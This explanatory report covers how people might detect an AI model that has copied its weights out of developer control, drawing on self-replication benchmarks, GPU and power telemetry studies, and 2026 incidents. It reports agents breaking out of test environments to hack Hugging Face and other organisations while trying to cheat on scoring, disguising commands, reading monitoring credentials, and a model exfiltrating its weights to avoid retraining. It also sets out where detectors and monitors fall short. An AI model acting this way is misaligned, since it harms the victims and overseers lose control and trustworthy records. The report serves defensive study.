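# Finding an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control

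## What is a self-exfiltrated AI, and what would finding it involve?

A large AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and for large models it usually takes GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies its own weights, without permission, to computers its developer does not control. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* defines it in nearly the same way, as "the AI stealing its weights and running them on an external server".

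There is no publicly confirmed case of AI self-exfiltration so far. This is only limited reassurance, because the public record would look the same if a copy had escaped and nobody had found it. Evidence on how people might find one, with help from AI systems they still control, is therefore indirect. It comes from laboratory experiments, searches for human intruders, and a handful of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software) got out of the environments meant to contain them.

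A language model produces text and normally cannot read its own weights (Hintze, 2026, *Self-Replicating Language Models*). But if a developer turns the model into an agent with a command line and access to the part of the file system where its weights are stored, it can copy the weight file like any other file and start a second instance of itself.

### Cases that look alike

News coverage tends to conflate several different things. When two OpenAI models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, ABC News (2026) used a headline about AI models that "broke free from human control". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's AI agent went ‘rogue’ and hacked another company*, the models were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, and the article does not mention them taking their weights with them. This was a breakout, in which an agent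 acts outside its permitted environment while its weights stay on its developer's machines. After a breakout, the developer still has the telemetry (the records that machines, networks and cloud services keep of their own activity) and can still shut the agent down, because every step the agent takes depends on the developer's hardware.

Redwood Research worries about a related case it calls a rogue internal deployment, in which the model runs inside the company's own datacentre with the control measures disabled. Redwood argues that this could be substantially worse than self-exfiltration, because the model might have far more computing power. The search problem is different, though, because the developer knows which buildings to search even if it doesn't know that the deployment exists.

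An agent can also use somebody else's model through a paid service. The agent's harness, the program that passes tasks to the model and carries out the model's commands, can run on any computer and send each request to an inference endpoint, the network address at which a company offers its model to paying users. Someone could make many copies of the harness, or it could copy itself, but every copy would stop working once the company closed the accounts. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) expect this route to matter more as models gain capability from longer computation at inference time, and they conclude that weight exfiltration "becomes a less central concern". They are probably right that this route is easier, since an agent can already buy such access under a pseudonym. It is also easier to shut down, if somebody notices the account.

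An openly released model that a person sets loose is closer to a self-exfiltrated AI. Its developer has published the weights, so there is no central way to shut it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that nobody can patch weaknesses in such a model once the defender no longer hosts it. But nobody has to steal the weights, so the developer gets no alert. Recognising the model also helps investigators less, because many people run the same file lawfully.

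After an AI exfiltrates itself, the developer can no longer log what the copy does or shut it down. The developer still has the original weights, which it can compare with any suspected copy, and its records up to the moment the copy left. Whoever or whatever controls the copy can also change it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* mentions fine-tuning (further training on a small scale) to remove the safety training.

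### Five jobs in one search

"Finding" an escaped model covers five separate jobs, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

Someone first has to notice that something is wrong. The developer might notice a very large outgoing file transfer. Other organizations might notice a cloud bill they can't explain or a server that has become very slow. Security teams track how quickly they detect intruders by measuring dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before anyone discovers it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites a median dwell time of 10 days for businesses, from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. In the paper's own experiments, each new copy of a model took 30 to 60 minutes to set up.

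Escaped models are presumably rare, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rented server in a million hosts an escaped model (the base rate) and that a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of the servers that don't (the false positive rate). The detector would produce about a thousand false alarms for each true hit.

Investigators then have to work out whether they are dealing with an AI. A hijacked GPU server could instead be mining cryptocurrency for a human criminal, and activity through the night could come from an ordinary automated script. One approach is an agent honeypot, a decoy computer system built to attract AI agents and tell them apart from people and simple scripts.

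Once searchers know they have found an AI, they still need to work out which one it is. The developer has the original file and the internal records, but it will only search them if it has reason to think the model is its own. A model fingerprint, a pattern in output or behaviour by which a particular model can be recognised, might provide that reason. Hintze's work gives some grounds for hope. Copying a weight file is easy and exact, so every fresh copy should carry the same fingerprint, whereas reproducing a large model by having it teach a newly trained successor is technically and economically infeasible for now. Searchers can therefore expect copies of a known file more than unfamiliar descendants. Air and colleagues suggest this could fail if a capable system switched to a different model or used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

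Locating the machines means tracing a suspicious account or network address to a particular computer and finding someone with the authority to unplug it. Identity records can help, especially if the cloud company ran a know-your-customer check, which verifies a customer's identity before or during service. Tracing is harder across borders. In one of Air and colleagues' experiments, a model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, using hardware from three different companies. An investigator starting from the last machine in that chain would have needed all three companies to cooperate.

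The last and perhaps hardest job is establishing that no copies remain. A copy that nobody is running uses no GPU and sends no traffic. It only takes up disk space, about 119 GB for the largest model in those experiments, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Some hardware supports attestation, which is cryptographic proof of what the hardware is or which software it runs. This could help clear individual machines, but any machine outside such a scheme would remain unchecked.

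### What a running copy needs

A copy has to run somewhere to do anything. Bollinger and colleagues list its requirements as computing power, network access, money, and stored weights together with some form of memory. The table below lists these separately and adds electricity.

| Need | Trace it leaves | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, and disk space for the weights | chip load, a new inference program, a very large file | cloud company, or the machine's owner |
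| Electricity | power draw | datacentre operator, electricity supplier |
| Network connection | the transfer of the weights, then ongoing traffic | network operator, cloud company; the developer, for the first transfer out |
| An account, or a hijacked machine | sign-up and identity records, or signs of a break-in | cloud company, or the victim |
| Money, usually | card payments, cloud bills, cryptocurrency transfers | bank, payment company, cloud company |

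The developer appears in only one row, and no one in the right-hand column sees everything. For example, a bank can see a payment to a cloud company but not what the rented machine is doing. The needs also trade off against each other. A copy on a hijacked machine avoids rent and identity checks, but the machine's owner may notice. Bollinger and colleagues add that the cloud companies and model providers with the best view are not the organisations currently watching for this kind of AI risk.

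Hintze thinks that the covert spread of a current model would be easy to detect, because models are so large that storing and running them is expensive, though he allows that better hardware and algorithms may change this. He infers this from model size, since his experiments concern replication, not detection. Air and colleagues agree that there are visible signals, such as large transfers and unusual GPU use, but they observe that companies working with AI move huge model files and start inference servers all the time, which makes the activity hard to tell apart from ordinary business. Hintze is surely right about a copy on a dentist's office server, but Air and colleagues' point seems stronger for a copy in a large GPU cloud.

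### Could a model do this today?

The AI Security Institute has the longest series of measurements. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark, which has 86 tasks in 20 families and divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out, replicating onto new hardware, and staying there for long periods. The five models in the original study could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of weakly secured systems, but they struggled with know-your-customer checks and with building lasting deployments. The researchers judged that the models posed no credible threat.

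Scores have risen steeply. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The AI Security Institute reports that the top scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for replicating onto it and 70% for persisting there.

A real escape would need all of these in sequence, without detection. Multiplying the four top scores gives about 22%, but it would be a mistake to read that as a probability of escape. The scores are averages over simplified tasks, and different models may hold the top score in different areas. The tests also run in a closed environment, where possible with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. In its summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute warns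 that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try. Low scores are more informative, since a model that fails the component tasks can probably not manage the whole. With scores rising, that form of reassurance is wearing thin. (A second benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), by Chavarria and colleagues, condenses performance on five tasks into a single replication score.)

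In December 2025 the institute still thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Palisade Research's Air study of May 2026 tested the whole sequence. An agent received a single instruction to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copy running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Across more than 1,000 runs, results varied a lot by model. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model (one with published weights), succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The larger Qwen refused often, and counting its refusals as failures lowers its rate to 7%.

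Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. The Claude and GPT models were copying Qwen's weights rather than their own, because using a model through a company's paid service doesn't give access to its weights. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude installs a model on a poorly defended machine, not how well it could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

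The targets were also easy to attack. Each had a single weakness and none of the defensive layers a real business would have, and the researchers gave the agent the target's name. Air and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which they did not test. They also note that a frontier model might need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than their Qwen models did. However, the models tested are already dated. GPT-5.4, the newest paid model in the comparison, came out in March 2026, and Hintze's experiments later used Claude Opus 5.5.

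To exfiltrate itself, a model must be able to do so and must also make the attempt. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, but researchers have provoked them. Air and colleagues cite a controlled evaluation by Greenblatt and colleagues of Claude 3 Opus, an old model. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in the control condition.

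Together, these experiments show that an openly available model can already copy itself onto a badly defended server when a person tells it to. None of them tested whether a frontier model could get its own weights past its developer's real security.

### The Arcadia Impact study

Much less work has been done on detection. The most direct attempt is the June 2026 study by Bollinger and colleagues, written for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They reviewed the literature and held anonymous interviews with 14 practitioners, among them AI security engineers, cybersecurity staff and people who use public sources to investigate weapons proliferation or human rights abuses. They aimed to borrow from open-source intelligence, the analysis of information available without covert collection, and from the methods companies use to track hackers.

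The study covers two scenarios. In the first, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates resources. In the second, an institution gives an AI system legitimate access to something important, and the system drifts beyond what anyone intended. Bollinger and colleagues suggest weighting near-term investment towards the second scenario, which requires only capabilities that models already have. Their list of 12 observable traces reflects this priority. Several of the traces they rate as most feasible to collect, such as procurement records and reports in AI incident databases, have little to do with a copy running on a stranger's server. The closest match to self-exfiltration is "unexpected external connections or replication across infrastructure", which they rate as high in value but low in feasibility unless regulators grant access to the data.

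The study calls traffic to inference endpoints the most reliable detection point currently available. That is plausible for an agent that rents its model from a company. But a self-exfiltrated model running its own weights on its own GPU doesn't need to contact an endpoint, so this signal is weakest in that case.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that their small team did the work in twelve weeks alongside other jobs, and that their interviewees came from the communities that were easiest to reach. They describe their frameworks as exploratory and unvalidated, because there is no confirmed incident to test them against. Their ratings of high, medium and low are therefore informed judgements rather than measured detection rates.

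The way they sort evidence by who can access it is probably more durable. Open traces are available to anyone. Semi-open traces require some extra access, for example through a third-party monitoring service or a freedom-of-information request. Closed traces are held inside companies. They include odd allocations of computing power, strange patterns of internal requests, and attempts to move the weights, which are some of the most telling signs of an escape. Outsiders will see closed traces only if a law or an agreement obliges the companies to share them.

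## How were the runaway AI agents of 2026 traced?

Most of what outsiders know about tracing a runaway AI comes from a few incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts based on their internal logs, and Hugging Face has described one attack from the victim's side. As far as these accounts show, the incidents were all breakouts, not self-exfiltrations, but they still show how long people took to notice something was wrong and work out whose AI was responsible.

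| Case | When the agents acted | Who noticed, and from what | Model identified | Public told | First act to identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 13–16 July, from its security telemetry | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 9 days |
| Three Claude models at three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 23–24 July, from old test transcripts | 23–24 July | 30 July | about 3 months for the earliest |
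| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August, from old test transcripts | August | 9 September | about 7 months |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known flaw and has to break in through it. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

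A technical report by OpenAI traces the events almost to the minute. The agents reached the internet on 8 July through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's production machines. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters (groups of linked machines).

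Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which is two to five days after the first command. That is faster than the 10-day median Mandiant reported for intrusions at businesses. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and this system raised the alarm when it connected several suspicious signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that no responder was alerted that quickly over the weekend of the attack.

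Unauthorised access to a server is suspicious whoever is behind it, so nobody had to recognise an AI to raise this alarm. Hugging Face then concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion. It had seen many thousands of separate actions coming from a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and the software behind them looked to the company like a harness for security research.

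Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack. It considered a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an openly released model with no restrictions, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released and only a few of its staff used. An outside investigator would have had no sample of that model's behaviour to compare with the attacker's, so even a very good model fingerprint would not have helped.

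OpenAI, meanwhile, thought it might be a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions in the company's research environment. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They also found that the agents had been keeping files, including credentials for Hugging Face, in an account on an outside storage service. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

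Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's internal package service. The two companies had been separately investigating the same incident. Willison's (2026) favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help with credentials that its own agents had already used in the attack.

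The next day, OpenAI publicly said that one of its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. The model was still unknown when Hugging Face made its statement the previous week (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

The tracing depended heavily on luck. The agents that set off the alert on 19 July were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, they would not have set off that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced them from the hostname, but neither company has said when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether it understood what the hostname meant.

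### Warnings that OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had several earlier chances to catch the behaviour. Its agents had been leaving notes for each other in the package service since May, and the notes gradually turned into a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which network services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and understood that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

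The agents then generated so much activity that the package service crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July by a different route.

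Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked as intended and the responders correctly worked out what was happening. They then treated it as a quirk of a hacking test, which is perhaps understandable because the agents had been assigned to hack. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

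The case matters for any plan to find runaway AIs by collecting more data, because OpenAI had the relevant data two weeks before the attack and had traced the activity to a particular test on its own machines. It had no rule about which agent behaviour should make somebody stop a run, and it has since said that it is writing one.

### What the logs could establish

The fullest reconstruction comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

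They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings depended on OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face's log of more than 17,000 actions was enough to rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials, but a log of actions doesn't show how many agents were planning them together, or where.

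A victim's log also does not reliably show an attacker's motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline from Hugging Face, which had by then concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and came to the somewhat different view that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had got them.

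Even OpenAI's records were incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. It also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully disguised some commands as others, although these were all small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs.

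OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained administrator rights on the cluster that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board, but says it cannot rule this out. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read secrets on 19 July that included credentials for the company's monitoring tool, less than three hours after the tool had raised the alarm. A developer searching for a capable model therefore has to ask whether the model could have edited the evidence.

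Shutting everything down took longer than identifying what was responsible. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were off. On 29 July, the company found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had missed it for six days, even though it controlled the systems it was searching and knew what it was looking for.

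### Anthropic's search of its old records

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day, 23 July, and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

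In these tests, Claude was supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Claude was told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and the outside company that had built the tests had misunderstood each other. The agents therefore did not have to break out of anything before they attacked real organisations, using basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords.

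By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity, which is probably the most important fact for detection. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had got into a database and obtained several hundred rows of production data. The other known intrusions were no subtler. One model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into.

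Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had installed and run it. This defence worked at least partly against the malware, but there is no sign that anyone traced the package to an AI model until Anthropic read its own transcripts weeks or months later.

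The first review missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and that this search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January one. Staff found these runs in August while preparing material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine dates the public disclosure to 9 September.

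Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. Those incidents involved seven runs, so the first scan flagged about 1.3 million transcripts for each run that was part of an incident. The scan was deliberately broad, and many of the flagged transcripts presumably contained innocent internet access. Still, this is an example of the base-rate problem, and it arose even though Anthropic could read the transcripts in full.

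In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these cases. "Ever" may be too strong, but the evidence supports the general point. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, and it acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

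Anthropic also had to correct its first reading of the transcripts, although the record of what the models had done held up better than the explanation of why they had done it. In July it said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

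### Other reported cases

A few other cases are less informative about tracing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident on 4 August in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and knew which model it was testing, so nobody had to work out whose agent it was.

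Two more cases appear to have had long delays. One involved Google's Gemini in May and was confirmed only in September. The other involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where the activity took place on 18 June, was discovered in August, and was made public on 10 September. These dates suggest that delays of two months or more are not unique to Anthropic, but they don't show whose records established what happened.

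In another reported case, cloud security telemetry flagged an agent called ROME for mining cryptocurrency while a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training it. If the report is accurate, the alarm came from the infrastructure the agent was using, not from anyone studying the model's behaviour. That would make the case more like the Hugging Face detection than Anthropic's, and the same kind of alarm might also work on a copy running in somebody else's cloud. But a mining alarm alone doesn't show whether the miner is an AI or a human thief. A training team can find out by checking its own records.

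### Would an escaped copy take longer to trace?

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, investigators used the developer's records to help identify the model. In Anthropic's cases they relied entirely on those records, because the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face noticed the attack and recognised that an AI was behind it, but the model was not identified until OpenAI compared evidence from its own systems with Hugging Face's findings.

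An escaped copy would leave its developer no such records, so investigators would have to rely on the victims and on whatever outside services the copy had used.

An escaped copy could still leave some of the kinds of clues found in July. The stolen credentials and the outside storage account linked the two investigations, and similar clues could show two victims of the same escaped copy that they had a common attacker. The hostname, however, pointed to OpenAI only because the agents were sending traffic through OpenAI's own package service. A copy running elsewhere would leave the names of other machines, which would help locate it but would not show which model it was.

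Nine days therefore looks like a favourable case for identifying the model. The cases with delays of three and seven months look even more favourable, because Anthropic could find the answer within about a day once it searched the right files. Without those files, it is unclear whether anyone would have found the answer.

The agents were also easy to notice because they crashed a service at OpenAI and carried out thousands of actions at Hugging Face in a weekend. OpenAI says there was little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer, and Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. However, Hugging Face did have to separate some decoy activity from the real damage. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably behave differently.

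It is less clear that these cases were favourable for noticing a problem. The developers had plenty of records but weren't looking at them closely. They might react much faster to a sign that someone was copying a valuable model's weights than they did to strange behaviour in a hacking test. Anthropic's runs also involved only 10 to 34 hours of active work each, which gave the victims little time to detect an intruder while it was active.

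The delays in the table probably understate the typical delay, because the table only includes incidents that someone found. The delays are also not independent. Anthropic began its first search because OpenAI had gone public, and it found the January case because it was preparing files for METR. Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed an intrusion by itself, and it is a technology company that already had an AI system reading its security telemetry. The owner of an ordinary rented or hijacked server may have no such system. But an escaped copy would have to use the server's chips whenever it did anything, and whoever is paying for them, as someone usually is, might notice.

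## Can its use of computing power give it away?

How visible an escaped copy is depends largely on how many chips it needs, which is set mainly by memory. A GPU works quickly only on weights held in its own memory, so the copy needs enough GPUs to hold all its weights at once. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes used to store each one. The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

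Mistral Large 4 has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, its weights take up 1.05 TB. Nvidia's H200, a common datacentre GPU, has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 GB, enough to hold the weights and leave 78 GB for working memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 2.1 TB. Fifteen H200s could just hold them, but servers usually contain eight GPUs each, so in practice it would take sixteen.

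A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues gave the same range from experience. He put the minimum for a frontier system at 8 to 16 GPUs, rising to 72 or more for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The higher figure is probably for a company serving many customers quickly. A single copy working only for itself could presumably run on fewer GPUs, though more slowly.

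| GPUs | Peak power | Rent per month | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.8 kW | $17,500 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| 16 | 17.6 kW | $35,000 | 1 in 940,000 |
| 72 | 79 kW | $158,000 | 1 in 210,000 |

The power figures follow Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which assumes 850 watts for an accelerator under heavy load and 250 watts of constant overhead. The rent assumes a round $3 per GPU per hour, but prices vary a lot between providers. The last column uses an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world had over 15 million H100 equivalents around the start of 2026. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that calculates about as fast as the H200.) The stock has grown since, so the true shares are smaller.

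A copy that runs its own weights is easier to notice than an agent that uses a model through a paid service. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (pieces of words) a day, which would cost about $75. Renting eight GPUs costs about $580 a day, even if the copy does nothing. The paid service is cheaper because the company shares each GPU among many customers.

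Smaller models need far less memory. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of its runs in the Palisade experiments, needs about 27 GB at 8 bits and would fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues dismissed models on hardware costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart", but the Palisade result suggests they are smart enough for some of the tasks an escaped AI would need to do. Nobody is likely to find an escaped AI from its use of a single gaming card, so the methods below can only help with larger models, or with many copies in one place.

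### What a cloud company can measure

A cloud company can learn quite a lot about a GPU without reading its customer's data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia's chips that measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out of the chip. Reading these counters once a second doesn't slow down the customer's work. The cloud company can also measure the traffic between its own machines.

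The weights of a copy of Mistral Large 4 would fill 93% of the memory on eight H200s. The memory would stay full while the model was idle, and power use would rise whenever it produced text. If the copy ran on sixteen GPUs split across two servers, the servers would also have to exchange data for every word. These signs would be easy to see, but a company running an ordinary chatbot would produce the same readings.

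Researchers have mostly used such measurements to detect secret training of models, rather than to find AIs that have copied themselves. Their aim is to verify international agreements that would restrict large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large datacentres. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from the other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the cases without training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on some kinds of disguised training it had not seen before.

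An escaped copy would spend most of its time on inference and would probably train only occasionally, for example to fine-tune itself. A detector of training runs would catch it during the fine-tuning but have little to detect the rest of the time. Even during fine-tuning, the copy would look to the cloud company like an ordinary customer training a model.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) separated inference from other work more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From these, their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy, including for AI models it had not been trained on. The largest model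 had 21 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Mistral Large 4, and every recording came from the same GPU.

Knowing that a GPU is running inference doesn't narrow the search much. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that inference would make up about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, so even a perfect inference detector would rule out only about a third of it.

Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that makes finer distinctions, telling families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy. It relies on a tool for finding faults in GPU programs, which adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. No cloud company could run it continuously on customers' machines. A family of workloads is also much broader than a particular model, and many customers would be running workloads from each one.

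Workload classification looks more useful on a machine that shouldn't be running AI. Suppose a university finds that something is using its physics department's GPUs at night. A classifier could help tell whether the intruder is mining cryptocurrency or running a language model, which matters for deciding whom to call. The university would have to notice the problem first, but that is easier for a university than for a commercial cloud provider, because the university knows roughly what its physicists are working on.

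### Comparing a machine with its declared work

Searchers can also record what a GPU's legitimate work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious, so they don't need to know in advance what an escaped AI looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one H200 GPU. He recorded its current while it was idle and while it ran inference, and fitted a detector to those recordings alone. He then inserted bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, into the inference.

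The detector caught all 188 scored bursts, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of legitimate work, which is manageable for a single GPU. If the same rate held across 10,000 GPUs, staff would face about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is far too little evidence to show that it would. They could presumably reduce the number by waiting for longer or repeated anomalies, but they would then miss short ones.

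Kimpson's test was also easier than finding an escaped copy. His GPU ran a model with 168 million parameters, about one six-thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4, and the hidden work was training. If an escaped copy ran inference on a GPU whose declared work was also inference, it would look much more like the legitimate work. Kimpson didn't test that case.

The method also depends on good baseline recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the baseline, the detector spent 99.97% of the idle time in alarm, a failure that is easy to notice. Including a small amount of training in the baseline was worse, because the detector then missed hidden training and raised no false alarms on legitimate work to reveal the problem. Similarly, if a copy was already present when the baseline was recorded, the detector could treat its activity as normal.

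A hospital or research laboratory with a few fixed uses for its GPUs could probably list its normal work and check GPU activity against that list. A public cloud would find this much harder because its customers can change what they run from hour to hour without telling anyone.

The readings may also be false. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, software on the machine reads the built-in counters, and whoever controls that software can forge the results. A customer renting part of a server usually doesn't have that much control, but an intruder with administrator rights, such as the OpenAI agents had at Hugging Face, might. A separate probe on the power cable avoids the problem, but somebody has to install it on each machine and keep the operator from tampering with it. Cloud companies would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

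A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated datacentres. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rough rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Inference has no such rhythm, because the system keeps adding and removing customers' requests, so the method can't detect an escaped copy that isn't training.

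A copy may also use too little power to notice. In the simulations, the main training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, but eight GPUs drawing 8.8 kW would add less than 0.01% to the load of a 100-megawatt datacentre. A meter on the building can't distinguish that from ordinary variation, although a meter on the individual server could.

### How owners notice stolen computing

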